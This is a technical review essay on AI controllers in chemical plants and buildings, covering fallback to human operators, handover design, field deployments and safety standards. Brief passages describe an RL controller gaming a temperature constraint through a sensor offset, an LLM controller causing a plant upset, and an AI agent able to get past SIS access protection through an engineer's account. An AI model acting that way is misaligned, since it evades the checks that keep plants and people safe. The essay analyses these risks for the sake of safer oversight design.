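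*Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, describes a model of autonomy levels from two associations of automation users, WIB and NAMUR. At level 3, people must step in whenever a unit leaves its defined operating conditions. At level 4, selected units run by themselves between planned shutdowns. In the paper's worked example, the company adds fallback strategies for failed measuring instruments only in the last step, from level 4 to 5. That seems late, given that a stuck gauge misled the supervisors at Buncefield and a false valve indication misled the operators at Milford Haven. A plant needs such strategies before it reduces the number of people watching.

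The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that models like these ladders may not describe how people behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real control rooms. The levels are useful for stating who is responsible for the fallback, but they don't predict whether that person will be able to carry it out.

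### Experiments in a simulated control room

The best recent evidence on this comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, and analyses the results of 87. The first group worked with an unsorted alarm list and paper procedures. The second also had alarm rationalisation, which filters and prioritises alarms. The third had alarm rationalisation and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI decision support. The AI detected faults early, explained the likely consequences, and showed a shortened procedure that changed with the state of the plant.

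Each participant faced three faults. In the first, a methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump power. The third was a cooling fault that only a field operator could repair, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until minute 18 during a flood of alarms.

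| Fault | Effect of adding AI support to on-screen procedures |
|---|---|
| Pressure control | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance |
| Nitrogen supply | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance and consequences |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | More alarms acknowledged, but no significant difference in errors or consequences |

The third fault most resembles what an operator would take over from an AI controller, and the AI support hardly helped with it. With 21 people in each of these two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But the large gains in speed on the simple faults clearly did not carry over to this one.

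Alarm rationalisation seemed to help during the alarm flood. Participants who had it made fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer. The longer times are an improvement because Amazu and colleagues' definition of "response time" makes it a survival time for this fault, although they treat the increase as a drawback. The comparison involved 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance, so the survival time (p = 0.002) is more convincing than the error rate (p = 0.034). Together with the weak effect of AI advice, this suggests that a plant should sort out its alarms before it adds an AI controller that will hand control to operators during alarm floods.

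*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, compared on-screen procedures with and without AI support for 47 participants (the reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48). With the AI, participants reacted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload. The final state of the plant was about the same in both groups. Situational awareness, measured by questionnaire, was lower with the AI, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it increased.

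Overall performance was also lower with the AI, even though recovery was faster and the grade depends largely on recovery time. The alarm flood may have lowered the average, since Abbas and colleagues report that participants with the AI found it difficult to recover the plant during it. They averaged each person's results over all three faults, so it is impossible to be sure. The two papers used the same simulator and faults, and probably some of the same participants, so they should not count as independent evidence.

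Eye tracking showed that participants with AI support looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, which may explain their lower awareness. Focusing on the suggestions is sensible while they are good, but if they suddenly stop, the operator may not have looked at the rest of the plant for some time. However, participants who followed the suggestions more closely tended to have better awareness, so the effect may depend on how people use the advice.

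The AI did not give up and leave its user to solve the fault in either experiment. Participants also knew that something would go wrong within 18 minutes, whereas a real operator might have had months of quiet shifts. Because of both differences, the results probably overestimate how well real operators would take over. On the other hand, experienced operators know their plant much better than students know a simulator.

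Abbas and colleagues' system uses a learned controller to calculate an exact setting, then checks it against a range from a separate model based on expert knowledge. If the setting falls outside the range, the system hides it from the operator but still shows the range and the relevant step of the procedure. This would be useful in a handover because the operator would still have something to work from after a proposal is rejected. An LLM controller could do the same whenever its validator accepts the type of action and rejects only the amount.

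They also propose a model that predicts from the operator's behaviour whether that person will cope, with an option to automate the task if not. Combined with an attempt limit, this could send a fault back and forth, because the AI controller would hand it to the operator after failing to solve it, and the operator would then be offered the option to hand it back after failing too. A plant that used both would need a rule to shut down after two failures.

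### What people do well

These problems do not show that people make poor fallbacks in general. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to control. Yet procedures, training and automation would rarely work without it, because someone always has to adapt the plan to situations the planners did not foresee.

In some emergencies, operators went well beyond any procedure to recover the plant. In 1975 a cable fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled the emergency cooling of one reactor, and operators kept its core covered with water partly by using a pump that normally supplied the control rod drives. In 2011 the tsunami knocked out most of the cooling at Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres from the plant that melted down. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand, largely within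 a day, and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. An AI controller that could only adjust setpoints and start spare pumps could not have carried out either recovery.

Such cases and accidents are both biased samples. When an operator notices a problem early and corrects it, usually nobody writes a report, so investigations probably make operators look worse than they are. Such recoveries can also hide recurring faults. At Buncefield, supervisors repeatedly freed the stuck gauge themselves, which kept the depot running but helped to hide how often the gauge failed.

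The cable-laying at Daini took many hours, and the teams could discuss their options and change their plan. Bainbridge similarly concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. An AI controller that first searches for a validated action and calls the operator only at the end uses up time the operator needs to solve the problem. When a strange fault develops slowly, it would often be better to call the operator first and let the AI controller help.

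### What the handover message should contain

A good message would begin with the decision the operator has to make and the time left for it, because the operator may not read any further. If the AI controller gave up on the reactor's failed cooling pump at minute 6, the message might look like this:

| The operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| What happens next, and when | Orderly shutdown starts in 2 minutes unless cooling returns |
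| Who is in control | AI controller has stopped sending commands; ordinary control loops are running |
| What is wrong, as measured | Cooling flow is zero; reactor temperature is rising |
| What is only inferred | Pump failure suspected; blocked line not ruled out |
| What the AI controller changed | Feed reduced by 20 percent at minute 4, still in force |
| What the validator rejected, and why | Further feed cut: too slow to stop the temperature rise |
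| What may be unavailable or misleading | Spare pump did not start; its status light still shows "ready" |

Separating measurements from inferences would have mattered at Milford Haven, where "outlet valve open" was an indication and a flow reading would have been better evidence. An LLM can easily mix measurements and inferences in one fluent paragraph, so ordinary code should fill in the measured values and the list of changes directly from the plant's records. The LLM's diagnosis can follow, labelled as a guess.

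An operator who reverses one of these changes without knowing its purpose could overheat the plant, as with the fouled reactor described earlier. The message should therefore display the changes prominently and include each one's purpose and whether it is safe to reverse.

According to a study Bainbridge cites, people must also know which tasks the computer is handling and how it is handling them. Once the operator accepts the handover, the AI controller should not send another command unless the operator asks for one, even if it finds a promising plan a minute later.

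### Would early notice and a shared log be enough?

A supporter of AI controllers could reply that most of these problems disappear if the operator hears about the fault as soon as monitoring confirms it and can follow a log of every proposal. Early notice would help. In the reactor example, it gives the operator nine minutes before the trip instead of four. For the drum leak, the operator gets about 34 minutes if the AI controller doesn't make the leak worse in the meantime.

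But early notice means more messages for the operator. If the AI controller resolves nine faults out of ten, the operator will have nothing to do for nine early notices out of ten and may reasonably start to ignore them. A plant could limit the problem by sending early notice only when a fault would trip the plant within, say, half an hour, or when a quick screening finds no single action that would work.

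The log is less useful when the operator has little time. Four rejected proposals, each with up to three commands and a reason for the rejection, could come to 400 words. Reading them would take nearly two minutes, almost half of the four minutes between the AI controller giving up at minute 8 and the trip at minute 12. During an alarm flood, the operator might never open the log. Reading it can also lead the operator towards the AI controller's mistaken diagnosis, especially if all four proposals rest on the same one. The log is well worth having for slow faults and for the investigation afterwards.

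Neither measure restores lost skill. To regain it, operators need regular practice in taking over from the AI controller, in a simulator that starts after the controller's attempts have failed, with its altered setpoints still in force and at least one misleading instrument. Some sessions should present faults that no action can fix, so that operators also practise shutting down in time. The results would supply the missing figure for how often people succeed where the AI controller has failed. Until a plant has that figure, its safety calculations should assume that the operator will not fix any fault the AI controller hands over, whatever the rules on human oversight require. The plant should also have an automatic shutdown ready in case the operator fails.

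## AI controllers in working plants: cooling systems, distillation and control rooms

Some AI controllers have run real equipment for years. Most are much narrower than the LLM designs described earlier. They use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make a small adjustment every few minutes, usually to save energy. Their owners still had to decide what the controller may change, what checks its output, what triggers the fallback and what then takes over. Nearly all the public information comes from companies that built, sold or bought these systems, so it is decent evidence of how the fallback was designed but not of how well it works.

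### Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built software that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, so the companies let the software apply them directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this worked. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints.

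The program first discarded low-confidence actions and tested the rest against a list of constraints from the data centre's operators. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own constraints before applying it. Because this check ran on site, a bug in the cloud program could not switch it off. The two lists could still have omitted the same constraint, and both checks probably relied on the same sensors.

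If the AI controller broke a safety constraint, the system automatically moved to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao do not define. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then took over in a smooth transfer. An automatic switch triggered by a violation comes too late if the limit is a trip limit, as the tank example showed. Google deliberately kept its AI controller within a narrow operating range, which gave up some savings but presumably left room between the controller's limits and any real danger.

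Cooling was 12 percent more efficient at launch than before AI control, and around 30 percent more efficient nine months later. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system failed over or operators took it out of AI mode.

### Two buildings where the AI sometimes found no action

The follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), is more informative about fallback. It reports tests of a similar controller on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers' partner Trane, which supplies building management systems, normally ran the chillers with fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations. The AI controller could override the settings from these rules, such as each chiller's water temperature or the number of cooling towers running.

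Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 constraints on its actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and 24 other constrained quantities over the next 15 minutes. For a quantity with an upper limit u, the controller kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the chilled water must stay below 7.2 °C and the average prediction is 6.9. The action passes if σ is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.4. This is a modest safety margin. Even if σ captured all the prediction error and the errors followed a normal distribution, an action right at the threshold would break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues tolerated small violations, which is reasonable for air conditioning but wouldn't be for a reactor's trip limit.

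If no action survived, the controller handed control back to the Sequence of Operations after one search, without reprompting. Stopping after one search makes sense here because repeating a search of 100,000 options on the same readings would probably find nothing new. The system also switched the AI off if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, and either company could disable it by hand. Trane then had to flip a switch before AI control could resume, so the AI could not repeatedly take back control on its own.

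This fallback was used in practice. Luo and colleagues describe control cycles in which the filters left no action, which they traced to conflicting constraints. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so rigorously. Several times, the Sequence of Operations took an action that the constraints denied to the AI, and it sometimes violated the constraints itself. Bad sensor data also triggered handovers. A handover could therefore happen because the constraints were impossible to satisfy together, even when nothing was wrong in the building. This will also apply to LLM controllers, so their handover rate will depend on the validator as well as the model.

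Luo and colleagues give no counts, although their logs must have contained them. They tested each building for three months, alternating daily between the AI and the Sequence, which gives about 45 days of AI control and 13,000 decisions per building.

The alternation also meant that the fallback ran each building every other day. On that schedule, somebody at Buncefield would have noticed within days that the emergency stop button wasn't connected. However, these handovers were planned and took place in buildings that were working normally. Even then, the previous controller's influence persisted after each switch, so Luo and colleagues discarded the next two hours of data to keep it from distorting the comparison.

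A controller can satisfy its constraints and still be wrong. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read about 1.1 °C higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, which the constraint used. The AI learned to set the chiller 1.1 °C above the limit so that the shared reading was exactly at the limit. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the shared thermometer is right. If the shared thermometer is the faulty one, the water is too warm and the constraint check can't detect it.

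The AI used 9 and 13 percent less energy than the Sequence of Operations, which engineers had tuned beforehand. These figures are lower than Google's 30 percent but come from a fairer comparison. The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was near its capacity and the AI had fewer useful choices.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a primary source, although Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind, say their core algorithm is similar to the one used there.

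Newer software for buildings can do more but has less authority. In October 2026 Honeywell launched Forge Cognition, which puts AI agents and digital twins on top of a building's existing systems. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. In *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said that Honeywell had not opened up the autonomous mode and that people would probably stay in the loop for two to three years. He also said he wouldn't deploy the agents without his control system in place.

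### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The best-known AI controller in a chemical plant adjusts two valves on one distillation column. The column is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither ordinary control loops nor more advanced conventional control had automated this, partly because changes in the weather kept upsetting the column.

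Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant, which then belonged to JSR. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers first compared the controller's behaviour, including what it did when problems occurred, with past operating data, and then compared its behaviour with live data. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the column directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

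The AI controls only the two valves, but it sets them itself, which is more direct control than OperAItor's LLM is allowed. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura says that rule-based limits constrain the AI and that the existing alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional operation. Yokogawa mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but doesn't describe them, so it is unclear what, if anything, would make this controller give up control automatically.

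The fallback is presumably an operator adjusting these valves by hand every quarter of an hour. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they could simply go back to normal operation, which was manual because the ordinary automation couldn't do the job. After more than four years of AI control, some operators may never have run the valves by hand, and the others will be out of practice. One staff member says that a person cannot work both valves at once as the AI does.

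Sakura reports no manual takeover and no off-spec product in the 35 days. Yokogawa's wording is slightly weaker: "basically, no human intervention was required". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The AI was apparently right, and the operators came to trust it. But people may be reluctant to end a record-setting demonstration, so the absence of takeovers doesn't show how often operators would have stopped the AI on an ordinary night shift. An operator who feels they must phone for permission will also be slow to use the override when it is needed.

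The companies formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. Sakura says the controller has now run for more than four years without "model-related problems". This claim does not cover any takeovers for other reasons, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection.

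The record may also cover more than one controller. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, but it later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Anyone quoting a failure rate therefore has to state which version it describes. If a future model doesn't work, the plant staff plan to fall back to the current one.

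### Larger units and a gas plant

An AI system from the Japanese software company Preferred Networks runs two units at the ENEOS refinery in Kawasaki. It has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, according to the company's announcement *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023), and a second installation has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the second installation monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, even while the refinery switches from one crude oil to another. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation.

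The companies want to depend less on experienced operators, who are becoming scarce. But an operator who takes over in the middle of a crude switch would need that experience to handle 13 moving valves. None of the three announcements describes what would happen then.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's AI agents jointly control acid gas removal. The companies introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases), about 5 percent less power, and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. Operators therefore still intervene, but Yokogawa doesn't say how often or why. The detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced these results.

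### Honeywell and Borouge: a more ambitious controller with less published about it

In June 2025, Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge announced a joint trial aimed at an AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025). A year later, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, after a live proof of concept at the Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi.

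The announcement covers both completed work and Honeywell's hopes. The proof of concept took place in a working plant, and in several pilots the software made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell planned to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026. Borouge International, the company's current name, still had to demonstrate the potential further and assess whether to extend the system across Ruwais and its other sites. Its chief operating officer called the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, but the butadiene unit in Kawasaki had by then run under AI control for more than three years. The two companies may define autonomy differently.

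Honeywell's descriptions also leave unclear which actions the product takes itself and which it only recommends. Honeywell says the product makes both "recommendations and automated decisions" and can act on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies. In Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder*, a Honeywell speaker describes a wider set of tools that help users decide which actions to take. A Honeywell designer told Control Global that the planned assistant would be a set of agents that "can monitor and perform actions". Honeywell hasn't published a list of actions the software may take without approval, and its announcement doesn't mention a validator, an attempt limit or a fallback.

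These omissions matter more here than at Yokkaichi, because Honeywell's agents are meant to handle abnormal situations. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* lists fewer unplanned shutdowns among the intended outcomes. Honeywell also expects the product to widen each operator's responsibilities and let less experienced people run a plant. Both changes would make manual takeover harder, because the operator would have more of the plant to watch and would know less about the unit.

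An extra 5 to 10 minutes would be very valuable to such a person, since safety analysts usually want an operator to have ten minutes to respond. But the figure is an average, and Honeywell doesn't report what share of alarms the software missed or how many of its predictions were false. Some warning of a fouled heat exchanger appears in the data, but there may be none before a pump loses power.

Honeywell launched an industrial platform in October (*Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition*, 2026). In November, its chief executive, Vimal Kapur, presented AI as the remedy for refineries and other sites where people can no longer keep up with the exceptions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

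Other products from 2026 leave the decision to people. Evonik uses AI models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios to advise operators at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, and reports using about 6 percent less steam per unit of product. ControlRooms, an American company, sells agents that detect problems and suggest remedies. It says they are in use at more than 30 plants (Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*). Its "handover" agent writes summaries for the next shift and is not a fallback mechanism. Panellists in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) expected AI to work alongside process control systems rather than replace them. They considered the Middle East furthest ahead and North American companies more cautious, partly because earlier digital experiments had disappointed those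 companies.

When an advisory AI finds no good action, the operator remains in charge. This fallback is much easier to design than one for an AI that controls the plant directly, although operators can still come to rely on the advice.

### What it would take to estimate a rate

The public record of fallback use is very thin:

| Installation | Time under AI control | Published information on handovers |
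|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Nine months by mid-2018 | Ways to exit, but no count |
| Two commercial buildings | About 45 days each | Exits occurred, but no count |
| ENEOS Materials, trial | 35 days | No manual takeover |
| ENEOS Materials, to 2026 | More than four years | No "model-related problems" |
| ENEOS refinery, Kawasaki | Since 2023 and 2024 | None |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Not stated | Fewer manual interventions, no figure |
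| Borouge, Ruwais | Not stated | None |

None of these companies appears to have published counts of plant trips or failed fallbacks under AI control. The lack of published counts isn't evidence that there were none or that there were many.

The one definite zero, from the 35-day run, supports only a weak conclusion. If takeovers happen at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in a time T is exp(−rT). This falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3, so a record with no takeovers rules out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only rates above

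r = 3/T.

For 35 days, that limit is about 31 takeovers a year. Four years without a takeover of any kind would lower it to 0.75 a year. To show that an AI controller causes less than one demand on the safety system in ten years, the design figure used earlier, a company would need 30 years without such a demand. Thirty similar units could provide this evidence in one year, but only if their owners recorded the same events in the same way.

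A useful record would include:

- the hours under AI control and the number of decisions, for each version of the software;
- every handover, including operator exits and lost connections, with its cause and the state of the plant at that moment;
- what took over, how long that took, and whether the plant recovered, shut down in an orderly way or tripped;
- every handover that failed;
- the demands on the safety system, both during AI control and in a comparable period before it.

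The last item is necessary because an AI controller could prevent more trips than it causes, and counting only its own failures would leave out that benefit.

Failed fallbacks are even harder to measure, since they can only occur during a handover. By the same reasoning, showing that a fallback fails less than one time in a hundred takes about 300 handovers without a failure. That would take 25 years at one handover a month, or about six years with deliberate weekly handovers. The daily alternation in the two buildings produced roughly 90 handovers from the AI to the ordinary rules in three months. If all of them worked, the chance of failure is probably below about 3 percent, at least for a planned switch in a building with nothing wrong. Deliberate tests should therefore include some with a simulated fault and some in which the AI program stops responding.

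### Why the record doesn't carry over to unforeseen faults

Even a perfect record at Yokkaichi would be weak evidence that an LLM can handle equipment failures. The AI there has coped with weather, changing feedstock and regular maintenance, which are all variations in a working plant. It makes small adjustments, and each can correct the one before. In the designs tested so far, an LLM acts after equipment has failed, and it may start a pump or change the plant's operating mode, which is harder to undo.

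An LLM that acts only on serious faults would also gain relevant experience much more slowly than the cooling controller, which made 288 decisions a day. In a plant with one serious fault a month, the LLM would face 48 in four years. If it handed over five of those, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 23 percent, and the faults would differ so much that even this range might be misleading.

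The fallback also differs, even where designers describe it in the same words. The AI in the cooling trials usually handed working equipment back to the ordinary rules, which had managed the building before, whereas an LLM that cannot resolve a fault hands a damaged plant back to automation that was already failing to control it. In the reactor with the failed cooling pump, for example, returning to ordinary control means returning to a loop that is already saturated.

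## Standards and laws on AI next to safety systems

Most published rules would allow that handover. They limit how much a plant owner may rely on an AI controller, and some require a way to stop it, but few cover what the plant should do once the controller runs out of attempts. The reactor with the failed cooling pump is a good test case for each rule. Its AI controller runs out of attempts at minute 8, and the SIS trips the reactor at minute 12 unless something restores cooling or stops the reaction first.

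### Control and protection under IEC 61511

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, separates protection from ordinary control. An AI controller that changes setpoints acts through the basic process control system (BPCS), so an engineer applying the standard would normally treat the controller as part of ordinary control.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists the reasons for separating the basic process control system (BPCS) from the safety instrumented system (SIS): a BPCS fault should not disable the SIS, engineers should be free to change the BPCS, and a separate SIS is easier to validate, secure and analyse. Plants change the BPCS far more often than the SIS. A new model version or a reworded prompt would be another BPCS change. Separation keeps such a change from altering the SIS, but the change can still affect how often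 the SIS has to act.

In practice the two systems may share a good deal:

| Arrangement | What the BPCS and SIS share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing, not even engineering tools |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
| Common | The same logic unit, possibly the same processor |

On a shared workstation, access protection prevents accidental changes to the SIS. An AI agent logged in with an engineer's rights could get past it, so the owner would have to give the agent its own account with fewer rights.

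Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the American committee for the standard, explains that an owner may claim a risk reduction of at most ten for each protective action in the BPCS, which means a PFD no better than 0.1. His example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the BPCS turns the flame down to a minimum, so the tubes don't overheat and operators don't have to purge and relight the furnace. This action is effectively a backup controller, and some owners delay the full trip to give it time to work.

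An owner may claim two such layers for one accident scenario, or only one if a BPCS failure started it. Marszal defends this limit with fault-tree calculations, and a simple example shows why it makes sense. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten for its own reasons, and the processor they share fails one time in a thousand. Two layers then fail together about 11 times in a thousand, close to the 10 claimed. Three fail together about 2 times in a thousand, double the 1 claimed. A standby processor doesn't solve this because it takes over only when the system detects that the first one has failed.

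In the reactor, the failed pump is outside the BPCS, so the owner may claim two layers from among the AI controller, a backup controller, and an operator who responds to an alarm on the control screen. The one left out gets no credit, however well it works. If the AI controller caused the upset, as GPT-5 nano did when it lowered the drum's level setpoint, the owner may claim only one layer.

The owner would also have to show that the AI controller reduces risk by a factor of ten. In OperAItor, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios without an agent and in 5 with the best set-ups, a reduction by a factor of 3.6. The scenarios were difficult and the models small, but an owner could not claim the full factor of ten on those results.

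In a second Kenexis episode, Marszal explains another clause, which bars analysts from assuming that dangerous BPCS failures that start an accident are rarer than 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same limit as in the HSE guidance described earlier. Anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to build it to the standard. Most companies round the limit to one failure in ten years. Marszal considers that pessimistic for an ordinary loop, since a small plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year. An analyst who used the same default for an AI controller would be relying on a figure that is cautious for an ordinary loop but that nobody has tested for an LLM.

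IEC 61511 therefore ensures that the reactor has a separate SIS at minute 8, and it limits how much the owner can rely on everything that comes before then. The owner decides how to use the next four minutes.

### "Not recommended" above SIL 1

IEC 61511 builds on IEC 61508, a general standard whose third part covers software. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition rates AI "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Engineers usually cite the entry as "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which sounds much like the LLM designs in this field, although the entry is much older. Developers can still use the technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

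The rating applies to software that carries out a safety function. It does not forbid an LLM that adjusts setpoints in the BPCS, but it gives no assurance about one. The railway industry's software standard has a similar table, and a 2026 draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, would state that the table is mainly for designing safety-related functions.

According to Analog Devices, part 7 of IEC 61508 allows that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". A diverse channel is a second path that works differently from the first, so one fault is less likely to disable both.

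Neither passage helps much in designing a learned system today. KAN is the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. Its paper *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* found no usable information on AI in the standard and reported in 2022 that the revision then under way was not due to add any.

For the reactor, IEC 61508 matters mainly for the parts around the LLM. If the owner wants credit for an orderly shutdown that starts at minute 8, the timer that starts it and the valves that carry it out have to meet the standard. The LLM does not have to meet it, provided its failure cannot block the timer or the valves.

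### Grading AI by its place in the plant

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It grades these uses by how directly the AI can affect safety.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
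|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions | Learned leak detector that closes a valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Model that diagnoses a sticking shutdown valve |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | LLM that drafts trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | AI controller that changes the demand rate |
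| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated from it | AI that summarises shift reports |

Level C describes the LLM designs well. An AI controller with no connection to the SIS can still increase the hazard by causing more demands on the SIS, so a separate network is not enough to justify level D.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for class II, but other known methods can cover what they miss. For class III, nobody has identified such methods. An LLM can hardly belong to class I, because existing standards depend on developers being able to trace each behaviour of the software to a requirement.

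TR 5469 discusses evidence such as how developers prepared the data, validated the model and tested the whole system in simulation and on hardware, how much those tests covered, and how developers deal with drift after installation. Its protective measures include constraints on the AI's output and a mechanism that detects a problem and switches to an alternative. A validator with an attempt limit and a fallback is one such mechanism. An owner following TR 5469 would therefore have to test the switch to the fallback at minute 8 as well as the LLM, which most of the published experiments did not do.

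ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set some, and its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The proposal for Part 2 keeps TR 5469's three uses of AI, so an owner who grades a system under TR 5469 now is unlikely to have to start again.

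### Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies conclude that systems such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may be unreliable and can make up plausible but false information.

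Choosing what to do about a failed cooling pump appears to be a safety decision. The agencies don't define "safety decision", but they define safety as physical safety, and a wrong choice could bring a reactor closer to a runaway. A designer could argue that the validator and the SIS make the safety decisions and the LLM only makes suggestions. That argument is strong if the validator can reject every dangerous proposal, but weak if the validator covers only some kinds of fault or if the LLM's failure uses up time that someone else needed.

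CISA also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does update the control logic, CISA recommends building in points for human intervention, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state. An obvious point is when the AI controller finds no validated action, although in the reactor this leaves the operator four minutes to intervene.

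The advice on fail-safes comes closest to covering the handover. Owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and have a mechanism that returns each AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They should also add the AI's failure states, including ways to bypass or replace it, to their safety procedures. At minute 8, a passive fallback would meet the literal wording of this advice, even though the ordinary cooling loop can no longer control the reactor.

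The agencies also want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. This is sensible for a water supply or power grid, where losing the service can endanger people. But if a reactor has no cooling, stopping it may be what keeps people safe. The owner has to decide for each fault whether it is safer to keep running or to stop, and the guidance includes no test for this.

Two practical recommendations would rule out some designs, or at least make them awkward. First, CISA prefers arrangements in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent way back in. This suits an AI that only gives advice, but a cloud-based LLM that sends setpoints needs a way in, and it needs the connection to work during the fault. Second, before choosing AI, owners should consider whether an established technology would do, such as a simple rule that starts a spare pump when the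 main one fails.

CISA says in the document that all of this is voluntary and that current AI standards mostly address office computing rather than industrial plants.

### What the EU AI Act covers in a process plant

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the AI controllers in many chemical plants do not qualify as high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An ordinary refinery or chemical plant is none of these, although a plant that supplies a gas network or a district heating system might be covered for that part of its work.

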